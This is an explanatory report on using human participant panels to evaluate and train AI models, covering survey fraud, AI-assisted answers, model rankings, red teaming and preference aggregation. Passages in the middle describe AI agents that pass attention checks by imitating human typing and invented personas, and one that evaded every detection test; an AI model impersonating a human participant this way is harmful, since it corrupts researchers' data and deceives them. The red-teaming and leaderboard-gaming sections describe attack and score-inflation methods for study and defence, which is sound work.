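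*Flagged for Fraud* shows why self-description and a short conversation may not be enough to verify participants. Three people posing as clinical staff passed a screening and joined a health research study. One claimed to be a neurologist with 20 years' experience, another a psychiatrist at a teaching hospital, and the third a junior hospital administrator. All three kept their cameras off in their interviews. The researchers became suspicious when the participants' survey answers contradicted what they had said earlier. The transcripts also contained vague answers and descriptions of jobs that didn't match how health care works. The case doesn't show how common such fraud is among annotators for AI developers, who may pay far more.

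According to Prolific's *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation*, the company checks clinicians against official registers in the UK and the US. This would catch an invented licence. But anyone can search these registers, so an impostor could give a real doctor's name and number unless the company also matches the register entry to the person's ID. The check also excludes doctors who trained abroad and have not yet registered locally.

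### Attention questions and known answers

Once a study starts, researchers can use attention questions to check whether participants are reading. Each question gives an instruction that a careful reader will follow. For *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, participants had to type the word "fiSH" with the same capital letters. The researchers excluded 69 of 509 people for getting this one item wrong or leaving it blank. Some were probably careless, but attentive people also have lapses. It is safer to use several short checks and exclude only people who fail more than one.

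A known-answer item looks like part of the normal work, but the researcher already knows the correct response. Researchers use these items to catch people who guess or lack the necessary skill. They work badly if the "correct" response is an opinion, because removing people who disagree with the researcher can change which content is labeled harmful in a dataset.

Known-answer items also favour people who use AI. In the keystroke study that found the shared locations, participants whose answers seemed to come from AI or another outside source scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. A developer who kept only the top scorers might therefore keep more of the people who did not do the work themselves.

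### Three screening methods on the same survey

Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults, conducted in November 2024 shortly after the presidential election.

The trap questions were about things almost nobody could truthfully claim. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one of four such questions.

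Sentry, a CloudResearch product, prescreened respondents automatically by asking a few short questions and examining their device, location and browser. Nearly half failed at least one check, most often because they gave a poor answer to an open-ended question.

For voter-file matching, the researchers asked participants for their names and addresses and looked them up in a national database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and the researchers found 73% of that group, so the method removed 64% of the sample.

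| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic open-ended answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost no change |
| Average effect of answer order (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

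The answer-order row shows how much more often people chose an option when it came first in the list. Attentive respondents should produce almost no difference. Answer order is the fairest of the quality measures because other measures overlap with the screening methods, since trap questions flag people for saying yes and the prescreening includes an open-ended question. Trap questions did about as well as prescreening on this measure while removing far fewer people.

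Voter-file matching made the sample worse because it mostly removed good respondents. Only 3% of people who refused to give their details answered yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed, so wanting privacy was, if anything, a sign of a careful respondent. The method also removes people who aren't registered to vote. Some bogus respondents passed the check by giving details that matched a real voter, though not necessarily their own details.

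All three screening methods made the estimate of the election result less accurate. Trump won by about two points, and the unscreened survey had the candidates tied. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had hidden an excess of Harris supporters among the genuine respondents. Screening can therefore expose a bias in who joined the panel, which needs a separate correction.

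### How often participants use AI

Pew classified only 1% of the open-ended answers as probably written by AI, but may have missed less obvious ones. Researchers used to recognise such answers by their style. Janet Xu of the Stanford Graduate School of Business heard from a colleague about answers that were longer, had fewer typos and lacked the usual snark. Judging by style can catch careless copying from AI, but it also casts suspicion on people who write carefully and politely.

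Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided this problem by looking at what people had asked ChatGPT. They first surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The researchers asked most of the 2,500 indirectly, by having them report only how many statements in a list were true. Some lists contained only harmless statements, while others also included one about using AI. Comparing the average counts gave an estimate of 14.2% without revealing anyone's answer. The two figures were not significantly different.

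The researchers then studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories and Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 cases, the worker had messaged ChatGPT while a study was open. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in those conversations. ChatGPT had done so for 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of all submissions, and the rate did not measurably rise over time.

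More than two thirds of the workers (68.4%) made at least one assisted submission, but the top 5% (21 people) accounted for 64.1% of them. Without those 21 people, the rate would have been 0.40%.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher than 1%, because about three quarters of the 408 also used another AI service more than once a month, and the study did not count help from those services. It could be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use AI more than the average worker. The chats also don't show what people submitted.

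In 55.1% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT contributed to an answer that was supposed to reflect the person's own attitudes, preferences or evaluations. This is a problem for AI testing because a participant who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits the chatbot's judgment instead of their own. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover because it checks only open-ended questions.

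Studies of single tasks have found much more AI use. The keystroke study estimated that about 9% of its 928 participants outsourced answers in mid-2025. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Open-ended questions make pasting more tempting, and these figures count people within one study, while the 1% counts submissions across more than 127,000 studies. A developer who asks annotators for written explanations should expect more AI use than someone running a short survey.

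### Agents that can pass the checks

An AI agent can complete a whole survey with no person taking part, which goes further than a participant asking ChatGPT for help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The agent kept its answers consistent with an invented persona and imitated human typing, including typos.

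This result is compatible with the low rate in the donated histories, because Westwood measured what an agent can do when given a survey, while Sehgal and colleagues measured what a group of real workers had done. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a managed panel also needs an account with a believable history and must evade the company's checks across many studies. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Westwood's experiment did not test whether an agent could do this. The chat histories do not rule out agents either, since people who run fake accounts are unlikely to donate their records.

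*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person and so were known to be human. Some of the tests were useless for spotting AI because more than 16% of the people failed them. Almost all the agents passed some of the others.

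Five tests worked well. One checked for typing that was too fast, too regular or too sparse for the length of the answer. Another asked questions that reveal an AI when its answers show too much knowledge. Two hid instructions in transparent text that a person can't see but an agent reads. The last was reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for detecting bots. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every agent that ran on simple instructions failed at least one. Agents with an improved version of Westwood's prompt also failed at least one every time they worked alone, but one of these agents escaped detection a third of the time when a person helped it.

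One agent, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on them, was never detected. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while people took 8.2 minutes and earned $1. Using it on a $1 survey would lose money, which discourages cheating there but offers little protection for expert work that pays $200 an hour. That deterrent would also weaken if AI prices fell.

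### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag 95 of the 100 assisted submissions and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 84% of the 590 flagged submissions will be honest.

The same detector would be far more useful on a task where 30% of submissions are assisted. It would flag 2,850 assisted submissions and 350 honest ones, so only 11% of the flags would be wrong.

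When AI use is rare, researchers can require two different checks to agree. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will flag about 90 of the 100 assisted submissions but only 25 honest ones. The share of flags that are wrong falls from 84% to about 22%.

Checking a worker's whole record also helps. Sehgal and colleagues recommend it because a few workers account for most of the AI use. An honest worker with 200 submissions would get about 10 flags by chance, while someone who used AI on 30% of them would get about 64. But errors are not always random. Someone who dictates their answers may trigger a typing test every time, and their long record of flags will then look like strong evidence of cheating.

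### Platforms' guarantees and independent tests

Prolific sells its panel with a "100% Human Guarantee", which refunds researchers twice the cost of any submission that its bot check identifies as non-human after the participant has passed earlier checks. Researchers get no refund for agents that the bot check misses, even if they have other evidence that the participant was not human. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who paste answers from ChatGPT.

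Prolific says the check was 100% accurate in testing. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it identified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers test the check.

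Prolific used this check on 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study it also funded. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% everywhere else. The low rates elsewhere suggest that false alarms are rare, because most respondents in those samples are honest people. The evidence on how many agents the check misses is weaker, because only five AI systems produced the 125 test surveys.

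The university researchers who tested people in person also applied their five tests to seven online platforms:

| Source of participants | Number of people | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
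| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These percentages may include people who looked up an answer or pasted text at home, so they are not counts of AI agents. The people under supervision could not easily do either. The samples are also small, and Prolific's 6.0% was not significantly different from the in-person result or from Verasight's 8.6%.

Even so, the independent test supports the main pattern in Prolific's own study. MTurk did far worse than any other source, and Prolific did comparatively well. The filters also affected the findings. MTurk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed those who had failed a test.

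Prolific's study concludes that differences between human participants across platform types are a bigger problem than AI agents. The company has an interest in that conclusion, because the study ranks direct panels like its own highest. But Mercer's survey, which Prolific had no part in, also found large numbers of careless or dishonest people on an opt-in marketplace.

### Review before payment

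The last check comes when researchers decide whether to approve a submission. According to Prolific's *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, each decision affects the participant's standing on the platform. This should gradually remove people who do poor work, if researchers can recognise it.

Approval rates mostly can't screen out AI use. In the donated histories, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Sixty of the assisted submissions were for studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. Requiring a 99% approval rate, as one of the Prolific studies described earlier did, would therefore let most heavy AI users through. It could also exclude a newcomer who has had one early submission rejected.

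Researchers also have good reason not to reject work. If 84% of a detector's flags are wrong, refusing to pay for flagged work would mostly punish honest people. It is fairer to pay for a doubtful submission but leave it out of the analysis. But the next researcher then gets no warning, unless the platform records doubts separately from the approval rate.

### Strict filters and diverse panels

Strict checks can make a panel less diverse, because they remove honest people from some groups more often than others. Prolific advises against using its bot check in studies that require assistive technology, since it may falsely flag the participants. A developer testing whether a chatbot works for blind users could lose the people the test needs. A typing test may similarly exclude people who dictate, and an attention question with difficult wording may exclude people who are still learning the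 language.

Researchers can't easily tell from the flags alone whether a filter treats a group unfairly. In Mercer's survey, the rate at which trap questions flagged respondents was 22 percentage points higher for people who said they were Hispanic than for non-Hispanic White respondents. Mercer attributes this gap to people falsely claiming to be Hispanic, not to careless Hispanic respondents. Researchers could check such an explanation by giving the same questions to people whose identity and background they have already confirmed, and comparing how often each group fails.

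*Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* notes that researchers must balance fraud prevention against privacy and inclusivity. The researchers who ran the UK focus groups decided that neither a switched-off camera nor an interest in payment was enough on its own to exclude someone. Someone on a low income may well ask when the money will arrive, and someone in a crowded home may not want to be on video.

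Researchers can at least report how many people each filter removed from each stratum, and whether the main result changes when they put those people back. They can do this only if the panel company shares the numbers. In *Clinicians’ Trust*, the company did not say how many people it had excluded or what fraud-score cut-off it had used, so the researchers could not check whether its filter had changed the mix of nurses and physicians in their sample.

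## Comparing models with a stratified panel

Developers can use a vetted panel to rank models as well as to find faults in a single model. In the HUMAINE study, for example, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people compare 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so the study also serves as advertising for the company's panel. They released the data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

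### Recruiting and pairing

The study's 22 strata overlap. In both the US and the UK, the researchers set quotas for three age bands and four ethnic groups, as well as for Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the US and supporters of five parties in the UK. Prolific's *HUMAINE* reports a target of about 1,000 people per stratum. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat fits three strata and could take part once for each, with full pay every time. The study collected just under 24,000 comparisons, each with answers to five questions.

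The median conversation had six turns, twice the minimum. A small AI model, GPT-4o-mini, checked for one-word replies, pasted text and other signs of low effort, and warned participants when it found them. Participation ended after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

The researchers ran a separate tournament for each stratum. They paired models using an adaptive method based on TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in online games. It estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, updates both after every vote, and picks pairs whose result is hard to predict. Random pairing would have produced many mismatches, and when one model beats another 95% of the time, one more win adds little information.

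Adaptive pairing mostly matches strong models against other strong models, so their raw win rates understate their strength. The researchers therefore needed a formula that accounts for each model's opponents, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

The five questions came from a pilot with 514 people in the US. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or following up on a job application, each with a different model, and rated the experience in 30 ways. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and the researchers could not statistically separate how well a model did the task from how well it seemed to reason. They combined the ratings into four questions and added a fifth about the overall winner. The answers are still related, so winning on all five questions is weaker evidence than winning on five independent ones.

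### A formula with room for ties

To allow for ties, Petrova and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula by the statistician Roger Davidson. It gives three probabilities for a comparison between models A and B:

pA = e^η / Z

pTie = ν / Z

pB = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here η (eta) is A's advantage over B for a particular participant, and ν (nu) measures how readily people choose "Tie" on a particular question. Dividing by Z makes the three probabilities add up to 1. If ν is zero, the probability of a tie is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with η equal to half the gap between the two scores.

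Suppose η is 0.3. Then e^η is about 1.35 and e^(−η) about 0.74, so Z is 2.34 if ν is 0.25 and 5.99 if ν is 3.9.

| Outcome | ν = 0.25 | ν = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 57.7% | 22.5% |
| Tie | 10.7% | 65.1% |
| B wins | 31.6% | 12.4% |

These values of ν produce roughly the tie rates that the researchers saw for the overall winner and for trust and safety. A has the same advantage in both columns, winning about 1.8 times as often as B. But with so many ties in the second column, the researchers would need about 2.7 times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A was ahead.

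### Adjusting for who is answering

A participant's preference may reflect their age, ethnicity or politics as well as the models' general quality. The researchers split η accordingly:

η = (θA − θB) + (1/√3) × (uA − uB)

θ is a model's baseline skill. For each model, u is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. The scaling factor 1/√3 is about 0.577.

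In an invented example, A's baseline skill is 0.2 higher than B's. For a 60-year-old participant, the adjustments add up to +0.14 for A and −0.03 for B. The difference of 0.17, multiplied by 0.577, adds about 0.1 to the baseline difference, so η is about 0.3. For a 25-year-old, the adjustments add up to −0.10 for A and +0.05 for B, which lowers η to about 0.11. With ν at 0.25, the 60-year-old would choose A 58% of the time and B 32%, while the 25-year-old would choose A 49% and B 39%.

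Small groups can look unusual by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling each group's adjustment towards zero, and it pulls hardest on groups with little data. A simplified version of the calculation is:

adjustment = observed difference × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ (tau) is the typical size of real differences between groups, and s is the standard error of the difference observed for this group. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a group appears to differ by 0.3. If s is 0.1, the adjustment is half the observed difference, or 0.15. If the group is smaller and s is 0.2, the adjustment is 0.06.

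Petrova and colleagues estimated τ from the votes, separately for age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups disagree consistently, τ for age is larger and the age adjustments shrink less. However, shrinkage makes a small group with unusual preferences look more average than it is until enough of its members have voted.

To check how much the model loses by ignoring combinations of groups, the researchers compared the tie rate in each combination with the rate they would expect from adding the separate effects. The largest difference was 2.0 percentage points in the US and 8.5 points in the UK, the latter for a combination of politics and ethnicity. But some UK combinations had very few comparisons. Only 26 came from Black supporters of Reform UK, so a chance error of 6 points would not be unusual for that group.

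The check is also indirect, since it measures only how often people chose "Tie". Two groups can choose it equally often and still prefer opposite models.

### What the panel preferred

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. To calculate this, the researchers drew many sets of scores consistent with the votes and counted how often each model came first. The probability accounts for chance variation in the votes, but not for bias in who joins Prolific. A version of DeepSeek-V3 came second, followed by Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, which were too close together to rank with confidence. The ranking covers models available in 2025 and doesn't show which model people would prefer now.

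The differences between groups may be of more lasting interest. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over.

A shift of 2.8 places can reflect a small difference in quality, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Prolific concedes that the group differences "were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". A developer building for the general public would therefore have had little reason to change its choice, but one building for young Americans might have preferred Magistral.

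Rankings also varied by question. Grok 3 ranked second for performing the task but eighth for communication. Magistral ranked second for keeping the conversation flowing but twelfth for trust and safety. One passage in the paper ranks Gemini first on every question, which contradicts another that ranks DeepSeek first for communication.

Participants aged 55 and over chose "Tie" 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. The differences between questions were far larger. Ties made up only 10% of answers about the overall winner, compared with 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety.

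These ties make headlines about trust easy to misread. VentureBeat reported on a later round with 26,000 people, in which Gemini 3 Pro had a "trust score" of 69%, up from 16% for its predecessor. The score measures how often the model ranked first on the trust question across demographic subgroups, not how many people trusted it. If ties were as common as in the earlier round, a modest lead among the third of participants who preferred one model could have been enough for first place. The article called the evaluation "vendor-neutral", but Prolific sells the evaluation method, though not the models it ranks.

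### What public comparison sites do better and worse

Public sites collect far more votes than any panel. Arena has collected 82 million, more than 3,000 for every comparison in HUMAINE. That volume makes it possible to separate closely matched models. Visitors are also unpaid and bring problems they want solved.

More votes don't correct for who votes, however. If Arena's visitors like long technical answers more than the public does, another million votes will give a more precise estimate of the visitors' preference but won't improve the estimate of the public's. The votes can't be weighted to fix this either, because the site doesn't record visitors' ages or occupations.

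*The Leaderboard Illusion* raised a different objection to how AI companies used the site. It was written by researchers from universities and the AI company Cohere, which had submitted its own models and suspected that the site was showing them too rarely. They examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many unnamed versions of a model before publishing a score for one of them. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

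Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is probably a lucky one. To show the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, as Arena was then called, replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to publish only the better score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. On average, the better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

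More votes reduce the effect of luck. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to vanish as new votes came in. On an Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead is expected to win 51.6% of the time. The paper's simulation produced much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's operators objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

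Some of the gain from private testing comes from real differences between versions of a model, and votes help a company find the version people like best. The operators consider this a benefit to everyone. In another test, two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Even if that whole difference was real, a company with 27 attempts is more likely to find such a version than a rival with one, so the ranking partly reflects how many attempts each company had.

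The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Companies whose models appear on the site can collect visitors' prompts, and the paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data. The researchers trained models with different amounts of this data and found that raising its share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators replied that this does not show the same gain in live votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The paper cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard rankings and live-vote rankings, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

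One part of the dispute was mainly about definitions. The paper put fully open-source models' share of the data at 8.9%, while the operators put the share for "open models" at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from models that make only their weights public, whose 29.7% would bring the paper's figure to 38.6%.

The operators first replied on social media, and the software developer Simon Willison complained that they had not addressed the main point, that companies could discard their low scores. The site has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. The paper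 had counted 205 models that the site had stopped showing without notice, compared with 47 officially listed as retired.

Fresh votes correct for lucky scores, but companies can still test several versions and see the results privately. The paper recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to a fixed number of versions, perhaps three at a time. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's rules, still requires neither.

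Surge AI doubts the votes themselves. It reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%, and it accuses voters of preferring impressive-looking answers to correct ones. The company sells human judgements to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes, and disagreement alone doesn't show which side was right.

### Why open conversation reveals little about safety

Arena and HUMAINE let people talk about whatever they like, which works well for finding out which model people enjoy using but poorly for comparing safety. Prolific says the 65% tie rate could mean that the models were about equally safe, or that most conversations gave participants nothing to judge.

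The conversation topics suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of it. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and sports, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. Someone who asks two models for a pasta recipe has little basis for comparing their ethics. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. Safety matters in those conversations, but a lay person may not notice when a confident answer gives the wrong dose.

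Serious failures may also be too rare to affect a ranking. Suppose that models give harmful advice in one conversation in 1,000. The study's 24,000 comparisons contain 48,000 conversations, since each comparison involved two models. About 48 of these would include harmful advice, so even if participants recognised every case, they could count fewer than two against each model on average.

The question combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. When a model refuses a doubtful request, one participant might trust it more and another might trust it less. Petrova and colleagues concluded that to compare models on safety, researchers need specialised scenarios, such as sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice.

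### Asking people to attack a model

In red teaming, people try to make a model break its rules. In an hour, they can produce the kind of conversation that might almost never come up in ordinary use.

Some exercises are open to nearly everyone. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024 with NIST, the US standards agency. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter the online qualifying round. The paper also covers a challenge in Singapore to find cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

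People who choose their own attacks tend to return to familiar subjects and easy weaknesses, so even a large number of attacks can leave large gaps. To cover the risks more evenly, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave each attacker instructions that a program had assembled from a list of options. The instructions specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be, and a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information, but let the attacker choose the topic. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a target group by gender, race or both.

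Weidinger and colleagues, all from Google, recruited 313 people, 225 of whom attacked a company model in 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. When the researchers sorted a sample of 3,976 conversations by subject, 1,013 fell into a cluster about gender bias and 645 into one about racism. In a similar-sized sample from a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, the numbers were 45 and 80. The DEF CON attackers spent more effort on passwords, personal data and how the model was trained. The difference shows that people followed the instructions, which is useful if a developer knows what to worry about. Open exercises may still be better at finding problems that nobody thought to list.

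The researchers also matched participants to the groups under attack. Members of the target group carried out half the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the other half for comparison. Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The annotators normally belonged to the target group too. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields.

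To test the value of matching, the researchers had outsiders rate some of the conversations about demographic groups. Outsiders alone rated 24% of these, and both outsiders and group members rated another 17%. According to the summary in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), members of the target group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

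Group members may recognise slurs and insinuations that outsiders miss, or they may apply a stricter standard to the same words. A developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. The distinction hardly matters if the developer only wants to know whether a group will find an answer offensive. It matters more if the developer wants to compare harm across groups, because each group may use the scale differently.

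Attacking a model can be unpleasant for people when its outputs insult their own group. Kim and colleagues studied this with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Participants used their own experiences of discrimination to design attacks. They reported stress and more negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency from helping to protect others.

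The researchers took precautions that developers could copy. The recruitment notice warned about offensive content, and applicants completed a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven because of their answers and gave them information about counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Because the screening removed the people most likely to suffer, the results probably understate the distress an unscreened group would feel. The study also had no outsiders attempting the same attacks, so it can't show how much the participants' experience improved the results.

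Red teaming doesn't fit easily into the side-by-side format because a good attacker adapts each message to the model's last response, and a message that works on one model may make no sense as a reply to the other. To compare models fairly, a developer could randomly assign attackers and instructions to models and have annotators rate the conversations without knowing which model produced them. Even then, a 20% attack success rate would measure how well the model withstands those attackers, with those instructions and that much time, rather than how often ordinary users will see a harmful answer.

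### Participants who supply the test data

People can also contribute the material that a developer tests a model on. This matters for models that process images, because researchers have often built test sets from online photographs without asking the people in them. They then had to guess each person's age or ancestry from the picture.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants received payment, consented to take part and can withdraw their consent later. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Developers can use the images to check whether a model detects faces or locates parts of the body less accurately for some groups than for others.

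The detailed labels help explain such gaps. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this partly to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer can then add pictures with more varied hairstyles to the training data, a more specific remedy than adding more pictures of women.

The set averages about 24 people per country or area, which is too few for reliable comparisons between most countries. It has about five images per person, and a model that fails on one picture of someone is more likely to fail on the others. The uncertainty in a comparison between groups therefore depends more on the number of people (1,981) than on the number of images (10,318). Because people can withdraw, developers who compare models over time need to run them all on the same version of the set.

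## Turning participants' judgements into training data

Developers can use the same kind of judgements to change what a model writes. With a ranking, researchers can go back to the votes and compare those of older and younger people. But standard training gives each answer a single score and pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, so the finished model may show no sign that anyone disagreed.

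### From a comparison to a changed model

Differences between people can disappear at any step of the process:

| Step | What the developer does | How differences between people disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Collects or writes messages for a model to answer | The prompts have answers that nobody disputes |
| Candidate answers | Has one or more models write two to four answers to each prompt | All the answers take the same approach |
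| Annotation | Asks people which answer they prefer | Only one person judges each prompt, or the developer keeps only the majority's choice |
| Reward model | Trains a model to predict the choices | One set of scores has to fit everyone |
| Optimisation | Trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers | A small lead in score turns into an almost certain win |

Sometimes this does no harm. Liu and colleagues describe someone asking two models who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, who was president at the time. Anyone who preferred the first answer was probably mistaken, and training should average such mistakes away.

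*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of prompt, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, and others a secular one. Neither group is making a mistake, so averaging their choices hides a difference in preferences that the developer needs to know about.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. They then train it to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible across all the comparisons:

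loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ converts the score gap into the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person picks the chosen answer. If the reward model scores both answers equally, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 0.8 higher, the loss falls to 0.37, and if it scores 0.8 lower, the loss rises to 1.17. After each batch of comparisons, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

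### How pooling hides a minority

Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% choose A with probability 0.2. Someone drawn at random then chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Widening the gap between the scores lowers the loss on each vote for A and raises it on each vote for B. These effects balance at a gap of 0.8, which predicts that 69% of votes go to A.

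| Group | Share of people | Chance of choosing A | Score gap if trained on this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 90% | +2.2 |
| Minority | 30% | 20% | −1.4 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 69% | +0.8 |

The pooled score describes neither group. It would be the same if there were no groups and every person chose A 69% of the time. Giving everyone A would be reasonable in that case, but the reward model can't distinguish that population from one with two groups.

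Optimisation then magnifies the gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For two answers, it becomes:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(β × gap)

β measures how hard the developer optimises. If the model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, it will now write A 69% of the time (leaving aside other possible answers). If β is 5, it will write A 98% of the time. People in the minority would choose B four times out of five, but they will almost never see it. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, doesn't avoid this, because it fits the same Bradley–Terry formula inside the language model.

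Developers can lose even more information before training starts if, as many do, they have several people judge each item and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, if three randomly chosen people vote on each item, A wins the majority 77% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.8 to 1.2.

Keeping participants' disagreements in the training data can improve the model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) tested this with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants. Training that preserved disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority votes, and five-point scales worked 22% better than a choice between two options. These percentages come from one experiment and may not hold for other tasks, but developers who already have several ratings per item can keep them all at almost no cost.

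### PRISM: recording who prefers what

A developer can find out which groups lose out when choices are pooled only if the dataset records who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records this for 1,500 English speakers recruited through Prolific in late 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The University of Oxford led the work, and Meta and Microsoft helped fund it.

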